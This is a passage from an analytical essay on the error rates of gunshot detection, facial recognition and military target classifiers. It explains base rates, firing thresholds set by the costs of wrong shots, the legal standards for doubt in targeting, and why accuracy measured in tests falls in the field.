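This measure counts false alarms as successes because its numerator includes every alert, whether or not anyone fired a gun. In Manhattan in February 2022, there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and 5 wrongly dismissed ones, so the score was 105 out of 135, or 78%. A hundred more false alarms would have raised it to 87%. If only half of the 105 alerts were gunfire, the system detected about 64% of the shootings. An army that bought a weapon based on a similar measure would be rewarding the manufacturer for false alarms.

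To measure how often ShotSpotter missed shootings in Chicago, Type Investigations (2024) and a local partner checked whether each outdoor shooting confirmed by police had an alert within half a mile and an hour. Even by this generous test, the share with an alert varied by season and never reached the 90% in the contract. Chicago has since dropped ShotSpotter. More than two years later, the city is still revising its plan to test gunshot detectors, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

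Phoenix has just extended its contract for FireFLY, a gunshot detection system that competes with ShotSpotter, for five years. Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, cites two 2026 reviews, mostly of ShotSpotter, that found no consistent reduction in crime and no evidence of better public safety. The evidence on FireFLY itself is thin. A limited 2021 study gave it preliminary support, and an internal police evaluation found faster response times.

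### When most alarms are right

Most alarms can be correct even when real targets are rare, if the false positive rate is far lower than the base rate. London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition cameras, which compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year, and the system led to 962 arrests and ten false alerts. Roughly one face in 3,100 belonged to someone the police arrested, while about one in 300,000 caused a false alert, so the false positive rate was around a hundred times lower than the base rate. If each arrest came from one correct alert, about 99% of the alerts were correct.

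Even with a classifier this good, precision depends on how many of the people who walk past are on the watchlist. In a six-month trial in Croydon, which the Metropolitan Police chose for its high crime, fixed cameras scanned 470,000 faces and gave one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The police made more than 170 arrests. The British Transport Police began a trial at London railway stations in February 2026. By June it had scanned more than 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

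Almost every alert in Croydon was right, while the only alert at the station was wrong. One false alert is too few to measure a rate, but nothing suggests that the station cameras confused faces more often than those in Croydon. The crowds differed, and the watchlists may have too. A shorter watchlist means fewer real targets among the same passengers.

These figures exclude wanted people who passed the cameras unnoticed. An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, though the force said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

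Facial recognition has an easier task than SKYNET had, because it compares each face with photographs of particular people. A Harpy's task is similarly easier, because it matches radar signals against a library of known types. A weapon that looks for "a fighter" has no photograph to compare anyone with, so facial recognition error rates from London don't show how accurate it would be.

### Hours and sites

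A false positive rate applies each time the system examines something harmless, so false alarms add up for as long as it is switched on. The expected number is simply the number of harmless things examined times the false positive rate. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among n harmless things is:

1 − (1 − false positive rate)ⁿ

If ten harmless people or animals passed an automatic sentry gun every hour, a false positive rate of 0.1% would make it fire wrongly about once every four days. It would have only a 19% chance of going a week without firing wrongly. A hundred such guns along a border, each with the same traffic, would fire wrongly about 24 times a day. In a decision support system, the same alarms would go into a queue for a person to check.

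The same gun could look excellent if its owners switched it on only during an attack. Suppose 50 attackers and ten civilians come within range in one hour. With a sensitivity of 90%, the gun would fire on 45 attackers and most likely no civilians. Over a quiet month, it would scan 7,200 harmless passers-by and fire on about seven of them. Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq in 2003 operated in conditions closer to the quiet month, because friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

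### Looking twice

An anonymous reader of Schneier's essay described how medicine tests for rare diseases. Doctors screen many people with one test, then give those who test positive a stricter one. The disease is no longer rare in this second group.

In theory, the same method works in the town of 100,000. The first check flagged 90 fighters and 4,995 civilians. Suppose a second check has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes. It would pass 81 of those fighters and about 250 of the civilians, raising precision from 1.8% to 24%. A third such check would leave about 73 fighters and 12 civilians, raising precision to 85%. But the three checks together would miss 27 of the 100 fighters, compared with ten after one check.

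All of this depends on the mistakes being unrelated. For two checks, the combined false positive rate is:

P(first check is wrong) × P(second check is wrong, given that the first was)

If the two checks make unrelated mistakes, the second wrongly flags 5% of the civilians the first wrongly flagged. But if it wrongly flags 80% of them, 3,996 remain. Even if the second check also flags all 90 fighters, precision rises only to 2.2%.

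Taking another picture from the same spot will mostly produce the same mistakes. Random noise may be gone in the next frame, but a shovel that looks like a rifle from above will look like one in every frame. ShotSpotter's reviewers have a similar problem because they listen to the same recording the software has already classified. Someone who saw the gun and called the police is a far more independent source, as is the London officer who compares the camera's image with the person in front of him.

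Extra looks can even increase the number of wrong shots if the weapon fires after a single alarm instead of requiring several looks to agree. If each look has a 5% false positive rate and the errors are independent, a harmless person has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm in 20 looks. The chance is lower if the errors are correlated, because the same few people then set off the alarms repeatedly. A maker who quotes an error rate per image therefore also needs to state how many images the weapon examines and how many must agree before it fires.

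Zaidan's score shows that more of the same data may not help much. Another year of phone records would probably have shown more trips to the places that made him look like a courier, because his job took him there. A call to Al Jazeera would have provided a different kind of evidence. A weapon usually needs different sensors to get different kinds of evidence. Those sensors can correct a mistake about what an object is, but seldom a mistake about whose side its passengers are on.

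## How the cost of a wrong shot sets the threshold for firing

Someone has to choose the score at which a weapon fires, however good its sensors are. The town of 100,000 people with 100 fighters shows the effects of that choice. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills everyone its classifier flags. The table's bottom row uses the earlier error rates, and the other rows are invented results for the same classifier at higher thresholds.

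| Threshold | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Share of shots that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| High | 35 | 3 | 92% |
| Medium | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Low | 70 | 500 | 12% |
| Lowest | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |

Each step down in the threshold picks up more fighters, but it also adds more civilians per additional fighter than the step before. The first step adds 15 fighters and 2 civilians, while the last adds 20 fighters and 4,495 civilians.

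A receiver operating characteristic curve plots a weapon's sensitivity against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the weapon along its curve, while a better classifier has a higher curve. The curve shows which combinations of the two rates are possible, but choosing among them requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The rule for firing

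Let H be the harm a wrong shot does and B the harm a right shot averts, measured in the same unit. If the probability that an object is a real target is p, firing averts p × B on average and does (1 − p) × H. Firing is worthwhile only if the first is larger, which rearranges to:

p > H / (H + B)

The threshold is 50% if H equals B, 90% if H is 9B and 99% if H is 99B.

The rule can also be used to infer an army's assumptions about harm from the threshold it chose. An army that sets a weapon to fire when a threat is 80% likely to be real has in effect assumed that a wrong shot does four times as much harm as a right one prevents, even if nobody discussed it.

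B, the benefit of a correct shot, is easy to overestimate because it covers only the harm that would have happened without the shot. If an attacker would do as much harm as a wrong shot (H), the threshold is 50%. If a locked gate would stop nine in ten attackers anyway, B falls to a tenth of H and the threshold rises to 91%.

Two American military lawyers have published a close relative of this rule. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose that an attack on a doubtful target is lawful when:

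value of the desired effect × its probability > value of the unintended harm × its probability

They then break down the two probabilities. For the desired effect, the attacker must identify the target correctly, the attack must kill or damage it, and this must lead to the result the attacker wants. Killing an insurgent commander may achieve little if a capable deputy replaces him the next day. For the unintended harm, the attacker must misidentify the target and the strike must do damage. When the target is a person, the chance that the shot kills him is usually the same whoever he is, so it cancels out and leaves the rule above. It doesn't cancel for buildings, since a bomb chosen for a hardened bunker is more likely to destroy an ordinary house.

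Schmitt and Schauss offer their formula as a guide to commanders' thinking. They warn against applying it mechanically, because nobody can calculate its values exactly.

### Adding the base rate

When a weapon fires on every alarm, p is its precision. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the odds after an alarm must be at least H to B. An alarm therefore justifies firing only if:

sensitivity / false positive rate ≥ (H / B) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

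In the town, the base rate is 1 in 1,000. If H is 9B, the right-hand side is 9 × 999, or 8,991. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% needs a false positive rate of no more than 0.9 / 8,991, about 1 in 10,000. The classifier in the bottom row of the table wrongly flags 1 civilian in 20, which is 500 times that limit. With the same stakes, a false positive rate of 10% would be low enough during an assault in which half the people in view were attackers.

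SKYNET only scored phone users for analysts, but its published results show how hard the condition is to meet. If 1,000 of 55 million phone users were couriers and SKYNET detected half of them, a weapon that fired on its matches would need a false positive rate of about one in a million. The best rate on SKYNET's slides was about 80 in a million.

A threshold can pass this test without being the best one, because the test averages over all the alarms. At the "high" threshold in the table, 92% of shots are right, which is enough when H is 9B. The 35 right shots avert 35B of harm and the three wrong ones do 27B, for a net gain of 8B. But the "highest" threshold gains 20B and loses 9B, for a net gain of 11B. The "high" threshold does worse because only 15 of the 17 extra people the weapon kills are fighters. That is 88%, just below the required 90%, but the more certain cases raise the overall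 average above 90%. The rule therefore has to hold for the least convincing case on which the weapon would still fire.

### A missile and a man walking

The same rule leads to very different results for a ship's automatic gun and a sentry gun on a border. The times below assume a missile detected 15 km away and flying at 300 metres a second, and a man detected 200 metres away and walking at a normal pace.

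| | Ship facing a missile | Sentry gun facing a walker |
|---|---|---|
| Time before arrival | 50 seconds | More than two minutes |
| Cost of waiting | Possibly the ship and its crew | Usually little until he is close |
| Chance to warn | None, unless the object is really an aircraft with a radio | Loudspeaker, lights or a guard |
| Result of a wrong shot | Wasted ammunition if it hits a decoy, many deaths if it hits an aircraft | A dead civilian |

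A low threshold is not always justified for the ship's gun. If the object might be an airliner carrying 300 people, and the ship has a crew of 300, H and B are about equal. The gun's main advantage is that few harmless objects fly low and fast straight at a warship, so p is often high.

Time matters because a shot is irreversible, while a decision to hold fire can be changed a moment later. The rule so far compares firing now with never firing. Suppose the operator could instead wait for a check that settles who the person is, and that an attacker has a probability c of doing his harm in the meantime. Waiting then averts p × (1 − c) × B and kills no civilians. Firing at once is better only if:

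p > H / (H + cB)

Suppose the harm of a wrong shot, H, is nine times the benefit of stopping an attacker, B, and the man at the border is an attacker with a probability of 95%. Under the simple rule the gun should fire, for an average gain of 0.5B. But if waiting gives an attacker only a 10% chance of succeeding (c = 0.1), the average gain from waiting is 0.855B, and firing at once is right only if the probability is above 98.9%. For a ship in the last seconds before impact, c is close to 1, so the threshold falls back to about the level set by the simple rule.

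Real checks, such as a warning, are less conclusive than this. A man who keeps walking after a warning may be an attacker, but he may also be deaf or not understand the language. Ignoring the warning is evidence that he is an attacker only to the extent that attackers ignore warnings more often than other people do. Even when a warning doesn't help identify an attacker, it can prevent harm by making him turn back.

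In peacetime, waiting before firing a border gun may also be a legal duty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) warns that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would probably breach human rights law. Outside armed conflict, that law allows force only when absolutely necessary, as a last resort.

### When a score of 0.90 is not a 90% chance

The rule compares H/(H + B) with the probability that an object is a real target, but a classifier produces a score. If the scores are not calibrated, a weapon can apply the right threshold and still do more harm than good. Suppose H is 9B, so the threshold is 0.90, and the weapon fires on objects that score 0.90, but only 60% of them are real targets. On average, each shot averts 0.6B of harm and causes 3.6B.

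Scores can be wrong in this way even when the classifier separates targets from non-targets as well as it did in testing. Suppose engineers calibrated it on pictures of which half showed fighters. On those pictures, a score of 0.90 meant odds of 9 to 1 that the person was a fighter. In the town, where the odds before seeing the picture are 1 to 999, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9%. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate, but in a war they may have to guess it. Other changes between testing and use can also make the scores wrong.

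High thresholds are also hard to check. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of shots at a given score would be right, testers would need about 300 independent cases with that score and no mistakes. If 98% of those shots are right instead of 99%, twice as many are wrong.

Systems that keep learning make this harder. Viveros Álvarez (2024), writing about decision support systems in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that any advertised success rate could mislead because new data keeps changing it. That objection is strongest for software that changes after testing.

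### What the law says about doubt

The presumption that a person of doubtful status is a civilian comes from Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Article 52 has a similar presumption for homes, schools and other objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes. Neither article specifies how much doubt is needed for the presumption to apply. At the conference that drafted the treaty, Belgium and Britain proposed that the presumption should lapse once there were reasonable grounds to think a person was about to commit a hostile act, but the delegates rejected the proposal.

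Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Sari divides this duty into four steps. Attackers must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is lawful, and confirm that what they are about to hit is what they assessed. The drafters rejected wording that would have required attackers to be right every time. What is feasible depends on factors such as the danger to troops who would have to take a closer look and whether a surveillance drone is available.

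This duty supports waiting in some cases where a simple threshold would permit a shot. A weapon might identify a target with 95% confidence when another minute of observation would settle the question at almost no risk. If waiting that minute is feasible, attackers who fire without doing so have not done everything feasible to verify the target. Sari similarly argues that, other things being equal, the law requires a person's involvement if that person could verify the target more reliably than the machine. He does not think the law requires it when the delay would destroy the military advantage and the machine can verify the target well enough.

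Countries describe the required certainty in different words, which Sari collects:

| Source | Standard |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the treaty | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not that the target is lawful |
| Britain | Only "substantial doubt" protects the person |
| United States | An honest, good-faith belief that rests on more than speculation |

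Norway's wording comes closest to giving a number, slightly more than 50%. The rule sets the threshold at 50% when a wrong shot does exactly as much harm as a right one averts. Many lawyers reject the Red Cross's standard as unrealistic, because soldiers almost always have some doubt. Britain adds that the presumption of civilian status does not override a commander's duty to protect his own troops.

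The United States never joined the treaty, and for years the Pentagon denied that customary law, which binds countries whatever treaties they have signed, included a presumption of civilian status. In its 2015 manual, the Pentagon argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow, The Intercept (2015) reported. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* describes how the Pentagon later adopted one. Under the new text, which Lawfare quotes, commanders must presume that someone is a civilian if they have no information either way, but otherwise the presumption is a starting point for their good-faith judgement. It would protect a stranger about whom a system had no data, but it doesn't specify what to do about a man with a score of 0.7.

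### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

American forces have also used a stricter-sounding phrase for strikes that people approve. In Afghanistan and Iraq, the rules for ground troops required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that a proposed target was a legitimate military one. Schmitt and Schauss regard this as a policy that can demand more than the law does, and they think the word "positive" misleads soldiers into expecting a fixed level of certainty.

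"Near certainty" comes from President Obama's 2013 policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. It required near certainty both that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt. The White House did not apply it to the bombing of Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, according to *Obama administration eases policy on preventing civilian casualties in Iraq, Syria* (Dilanian, 2014).

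The Trump administration's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017) replaced that policy. According to Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*, the new rules reportedly required only reasonable certainty that the target was present, but still required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. President Biden tightened the policy again in October 2022. Kokotakis (2023) reported that Biden's memorandum required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones, and near certainty that no civilians would be harmed.

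The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) states that President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and brought back the rules from his first term. The present standards for these strikes therefore appear to be reasonable certainty about the target and near certainty about civilians.

The two standards fit together awkwardly. If the man in the car is not the militant the attackers expect, he may well be a civilian, so doubt about the target is also doubt about whether a civilian will die. Suppose reasonable certainty meant 90% and near certainty 99%. A case that only just met the weaker standard would be ten times as likely to be a mistake as one that only just met the stricter standard. Under the rule, the weaker standard would imply that a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a right one is good, instead of 99 times.

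The list of permitted targets can matter as much as the required certainty. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that the 2025 change also widened the range of people commanders could target. Under a wider list, a death that would previously have counted as an error may count as a correct strike, even though identification is no better. Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the Pentagon's broader retreat from its work on civilian harm has contributed to more civilian casualties.

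### Whether doubt can have a number

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that no number in a target profile can settle whether a person is a civilian. In one of its examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for himself, he keeps his protection, but if he is helping the enemy, he is taking a direct part in the fighting and soldiers may attack him. A sensor might record the same theft in both cases. The ICRC concludes that such judgements depend on context and that people must make them.

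Sari also thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk from a misidentification. But he argues that a machine can apply the presumption of civilian status, since a weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level treats doubtful objects as civilian, as the rule requires. For Sari, the remaining question is whether a reasonable commander would accept that level in the circumstances.

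Sari's argument works well for factual doubt, because testers can show a classifier a thousand vehicles, some of them rocket launchers, and count how often it is right. It works less well for the thief, because testers would first have to know why each thief in their data stole and agree on which reasons count as taking part in the fighting, a question lawyers still dispute.

In practice, a weapon that fires on a classifier's score always has a threshold. Refusing to put a number on doubt therefore rules out using such weapons against some targets. If a commander does use one, it still has a threshold, and stating the number at least lets others ask what value of H it implies.

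A fixed threshold can also become outdated, because the value of a strike can change after launch. Schmitt and Schauss observe that attacking troops who are retreating in disarray is usually worth less than attacking troops who are fighting. Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition to protect an advance, and the enemy starts to flee ten minutes later. The strike is now worth less, so the threshold should rise, but the munition will keep the old one unless someone can update it. The ICRC wants users to judge all possible strikes before activation, allowing for foreseeable changes. Sari replies that users cannot fully verify a target that the weapon has not yet found.

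### Whether military gain belongs in the calculation

Under the laws of war, attackers must first establish that a target is lawful. At this step, the prohibition on attacking civilians makes no exception for a large military gain. Attackers normally weigh civilian lives against military advantage only afterward, under the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive compared with the advantage. Schmitt and Schauss bring a similar weighing into the first step. The more valuable the target, the more doubt they would tolerate about whether it is lawful.

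Taken alone, Schmitt and Schauss's formula could permit a strike that would probably kill a family instead of its target. Suppose good intelligence places an insurgent commander in one of ten identical houses, with a family in each of the others. A strike on any one house has a 10% chance of hitting the right one. The formula would permit that strike if killing the commander were worth more than nine times the harm of killing a family. Schmitt and Schauss accept that attackers must not act on speculation, but this 10% chance is based on evidence.

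The legal scholar Adil Haque would prohibit that strike. As Schmitt and Schauss describe his proposal, an attacker must always reasonably believe that the target is lawful, and the evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it. The required certainty rises above that minimum as the military stakes fall. Haque imagines a soldier who sees three armed men. The soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents if they pose no immediate threat, but only has to meet the minimum if they seem about to attack a much larger number of people.

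Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, would vary the required level of certainty by type of target, borrowing from American law on police searches. Attacking enemy soldiers or equipment would require only reasonable suspicion, while attacking civilians thought to be fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence. For unconventional targets far from active hostilities, he proposes something like clear and convincing proof.

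Schmitt and Schauss have a good argument for considering stakes at this step. According to the Red Cross's own 2009 guidance, the acceptable level of doubt depends partly on urgency and on the harm a mistake could do to the attacking forces and to protected people. This guidance supports weighing the danger to both groups, but it does not show that a sufficiently valuable target may justify shooting at someone who is probably a civilian.

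Haque's minimum avoids the problem of the ten houses while keeping most of what is useful in the formula. A weapon that applied it would set its firing threshold at a fixed floor or at H/(H + B), whichever is higher. A large military gain could then never lower the threshold below the floor, but the threshold could still rise if a mistaken shot would do great harm. Haque also holds that killing an innocent person by mistake is worse than mistakenly sparing someone who goes on to kill one. If he is right, H is larger than B even when equal numbers of innocent lives are at risk, and the ship that might be facing an airliner needs more than a 50% chance that the object is a missile before it fires.

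## Why accuracy measured in tests drops in the field

A crew can apply a firing threshold only if they know how often their classifier is wrong. Engineers estimate this by testing the classifier on images collected earlier, often in another country or season. Distribution shift is any difference between the test or training images and the input the classifier receives in use. When the shift is large, the measured error rates can be badly wrong.

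*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct answers stay the same, as when a tank is covered in snow. A label shift changes how common each category is, as when the invented classifier moved to a town where fighters were rarer. In a concept shift, the correct answer for the same picture changes. A plain van might be a civilian object until an army starts using such vans to carry assault troops. Engineers can add snowy tanks to the training images and adjust scores for a new base rate, but adding more pictures of vans will not solve the concept shift, because the pictures don't show who is inside.

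### Project Maven outside the desert

The fullest public account of such a drop, in the American decision support system Project Maven, comes from a 2026 book for which the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed hundreds of people. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), adds that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan in 2018, mistook trees for people. Later models had success rates of 70% in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

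Detection was at least as poor in Ukraine in 2022. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms could not recognise objects in snow or tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. The team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the software, and the scores then began to recover.

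These percentages come without sample sizes or a definition of success. Manson says the team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human analysts. In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data, since repeated by Air Force Times, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84% of the time. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are two years old, and the military has probably retrained many of the models since.

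A single accuracy figure also combines missed objects with false positives. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten false positives per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, searching an area 30 km by 30 km would produce 9,000. Maven's analysts can discard these, but an autonomous weapon that fired on the same detections would have no analyst to discard them.

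### Angle, weather and camouflage

A change in viewing angle can reduce accuracy as much as a move to a new country. The effect is easy to measure with radar, because a vehicle's radar image is dominated by a few bright points where corners and flat plates reflect the beam back. Even a small change of angle may alter which points are brightest, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field.

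*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured the drop in accuracy using radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models, taken from 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees above the horizontal. Shaya trained a neural network on some of these angles and tested it on the others, always with 230 images per model. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Gap to the nearest training angle | Correct |
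|---|---|
| None (one training angle) | 83–89% |
| 15 degrees | 57% |
| 30 degrees | 39% |
| 45 degrees | 26% |

Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. At a gap of 15 degrees, the network was right 58% of the time after training at one angle and 56% after training at three. A munition that circles at a distance and then dives may see its target from several angles in one attack, so its makers would need many images from each. Shaya's task may have been harder than a weapon's, though, because an army would not need its weapon to tell two models of family car apart.

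Camera images also vary in quality. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a publicly available classifier on 289 pictures of military vehicles, cut from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The classifier was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and only 45% on the third. The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO, link the differences to video quality. The sensor's condition can also change in use. Manson says a drop of sea spray on a drone boat's only lens can interrupt its tracking.

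In another TNO study, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues trained a detector on military vehicles without camouflage and tested it on photographs of vehicles under branches, nets and other coverings. Its performance fell substantially. Most vehicles were close to the camera and still easy to see, but the camouflage hid the details that distinguish one armoured vehicle from another.

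### Too few of the right pictures

Stein and colleagues had only 24 training images for each type of vehicle, while training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000. A driverless car company can send out more cars to film more pedestrians, but nobody can easily photograph Russian missile launchers from every side. Militaries may have plenty of overhead footage but hardly any from other viewpoints. Some cases are missing altogether because they are too rare, expensive or dangerous to record.

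One way around the shortage of military pictures is to use detectors trained on civilian ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of these public detectors on 3,316 video frames from a military site in France and a snowy test site in Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without telling military vehicles from civilian ones. The best scored 29 out of 100 on average precision, a measure that rewards finding more objects with fewer false alarms. On a stricter version of the measure, none scored above 10 for small objects seen from the air.

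Strict scoring explains some of the drop in accuracy. A detector could lose points for finding a tank but drawing a box that leaves out the gun barrel. Even so, Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images remains crucial.

Artificial images can also fill gaps in the training data, but only gaps that somebody has noticed. Stein and colleagues used image-generating AI to add camouflage to their training photographs. This raised the detector's score, out of 100, by 20 points for foliage and 14 for netting. For multi-spectral camouflage, which hides vehicles from several kinds of sensor, the gain was only about 4 points, even after they trained the image generator further.

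### Features that match the label by accident

A classifier learns whatever separates the categories in its training images, and that may have nothing to do with the target. People often illustrate this with a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks. The network did very well, but then someone realised that the tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so it had learned to recognise the weather. The story may well be a legend. Versions differ on the decade, the army and whether the clue was the weather or the time of day, and no one has found a published record of the experiment.

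For more than 25 years, radar researchers have tested classifiers on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Modern networks classify about 99% of the images correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge, and trained a network on the result. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The training and test images shared the same background, so the network could identify the vehicle from the ground alone.

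The standard MSTAR test does not reveal this weakness. It also does not reveal sensitivity to angle, because engineers train on images taken at 17 degrees and test on images taken at nearly the same angle, 15 degrees. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduced a much larger image set with more angles and several scenes, and Shaya's 40 civilian vehicles come from it. With the vehicles blanked out, a network still classified 63% of the images correctly in the ordinary test.

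Shaya then trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil and tested it in a factory area, a city and woodland:

| What the network saw | Correct in the training scenes | Correct in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97% | 23% |
| Background only | 76% | 7% |
| Vehicle and a little ground around it | 95% | 31% |

Hiding most of the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points, so the background had been causing some of the errors. But even with most of it hidden, accuracy still fell from 95% to 31% in the new scenes, so accidental background features account for only a small part of the drop. In cluttered places, other objects can hide part of a vehicle or overlap with it in the radar image, which may explain some of the rest.

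More training on radar images did not remove the problem. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network already trained on about 180,000 of them. It scored almost the same as the first network on the standard test, but 4 to 6 points higher when the vehicle was removed from the images. The standard test therefore did not show that SARATR-X was relying more on the background.

### Wrong with 90% confidence

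In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target recognition program. Engineers had trained it to find a single missile using data from a sensor viewing at an oblique angle, then tested it on finding several missiles using data from another sensor viewing from almost straight above. It was right about 25% of the time. Defense One reported his account under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its measured accuracy, and Simpson found this overconfidence more worrying than the low accuracy. He did not say how many images the test used.

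A weapon with a threshold of 0.90 could have fired on such answers, although about three in four of them were wrong.

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs follows from how many classifiers compute their scores. A typical neural network produces a raw number for each category and converts these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. With two categories, the share for the leading one is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

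Here d is the gap between the two raw numbers. A gap of 2.2 gives a score of 90%, and a gap of 4.4 gives 99%. The formula doesn't measure whether the input resembles anything in the training data. If the only categories are "tank" and "truck", the network must divide 100% between them even when the camera shows a combine harvester. If the harvester strongly displays a feature that the network associates with tanks, the gap will be wide and the score high. A weapon could be built to hold fire on unfamiliar inputs, but it would need more than this score to recognise them.

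Shaya found a related effect when a few vehicle models lacked training images from the test angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised 22% of the images when no model had training images from that angle. When most models had them, it recognised only 9% of the images of the models that lacked them, and mistook most of the rest for models it had seen from that angle. All the vehicles were civilian, but the result suggests that if a weapon's image library shows enemy vehicles from every side and civilian ones from only a few, adding more pictures of enemy vehicles could make the weapon more likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

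### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers show a weapon n harmless objects and it never raises a false alarm. This doesn't prove that its false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of a clean result is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so:

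upper limit ≈ 3 / n

| Harmless objects tested without a false alarm | 95% upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The weapon in the invented town needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000. To show that it met this limit, its makers would have to test it on 30,000 harmless objects without a false alarm, or on about 47,000 if it made one. Even a weapon twice as good as required (1 in 20,000) has only a 22% chance of passing the 30,000-object test without a false alarm. A weapon therefore has to be far better than required to pass reliably.

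The trials must also be independent. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in 20 minutes, but if they all show the same parked van, they amount to little more than one trial. Liezenga and colleagues had 3,316 frames, but all the aerial footage came from one place in France and all the ground footage from one place in Norway, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the difference between the two views was due to the place or the weather.

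### Why a representative test is hard to build

A drone over a busy city might film 30,000 different harmless vehicles in a day. Covering the conditions the weapon will encounter is harder, and the 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose all 30,000 vehicles were filmed in clear weather, but one in ten of the objects the weapon later encounters is in snow, where the weapon's false positive rate is 1%. Snow alone then adds 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000, to the overall rate, which is ten times the limit the test seemed to establish.

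Testers have to guess what the next war will look like. The Pentagon started Maven with a possible war against China in mind, first used it in Somalia and came to rely on it in Ukraine. An enemy may also try to deceive the classifier, so even test data that perfectly represented last year's battlefield may not represent this year's.

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that some failures of autonomous systems are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Soldiers can watch for a mistake that a test has revealed, such as a camera confusing trees with people, but they have no warning of one that nobody thought to test for, such as an infrared sensor mistaking a cluster of radiators for people. Even visible mistakes can go unmentioned. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*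 reports that an executive at a military sensor company boasted in 2020 that its algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, although the demonstration video marked a man walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets.

Monitoring a model after deployment could reveal some shifts in the data that testers missed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) considers this for drones, which may have to run the monitoring on board with little computing power and time. If the monitoring detected a shift, engineers would still have to repair the model.

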